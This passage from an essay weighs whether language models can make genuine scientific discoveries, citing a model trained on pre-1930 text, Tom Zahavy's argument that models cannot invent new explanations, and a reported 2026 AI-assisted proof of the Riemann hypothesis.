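Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with inventions from just after 1930, including the helicopter and the photocopier, but they have not yet reported results. They did measure how well Talkie predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Its loss rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. No one in 1930 could have predicted most of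 this later history, so the higher loss does not show that Talkie lacks intelligence.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks such a model would fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he divides discovery into finding patterns in data, deducing consequences from assumptions, and inventing new explanations. He argues that language models have mastered the first and are quickly mastering the second, but lack a mechanism for the third. Einstein had few observations to go on, so Zahavy thinks a system that learns by compressing data could not have found Einstein's theory.

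Ten months later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported. The proof makes a broad version of this argument harder to defend. No one had found a proof before, so copying any one person would not have been enough. Zahavy could reply that a proof is deduction and that explaining gravity takes a different kind of leap, but long proofs often depend on inventing a useful concept, and the line between deduction and invention is not obvious.

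The proof is also much better evidence about finished AI systems than about what prediction alone can achieve. Claude had gone through reinforcement learning, and it could check its steps with a computer, which a model that only continues text cannot do. The strongest published evidence that a model trained only to predict can outperform the people it learned from still comes from a chess program that was trained on weak players and made fewer of their mistakes.
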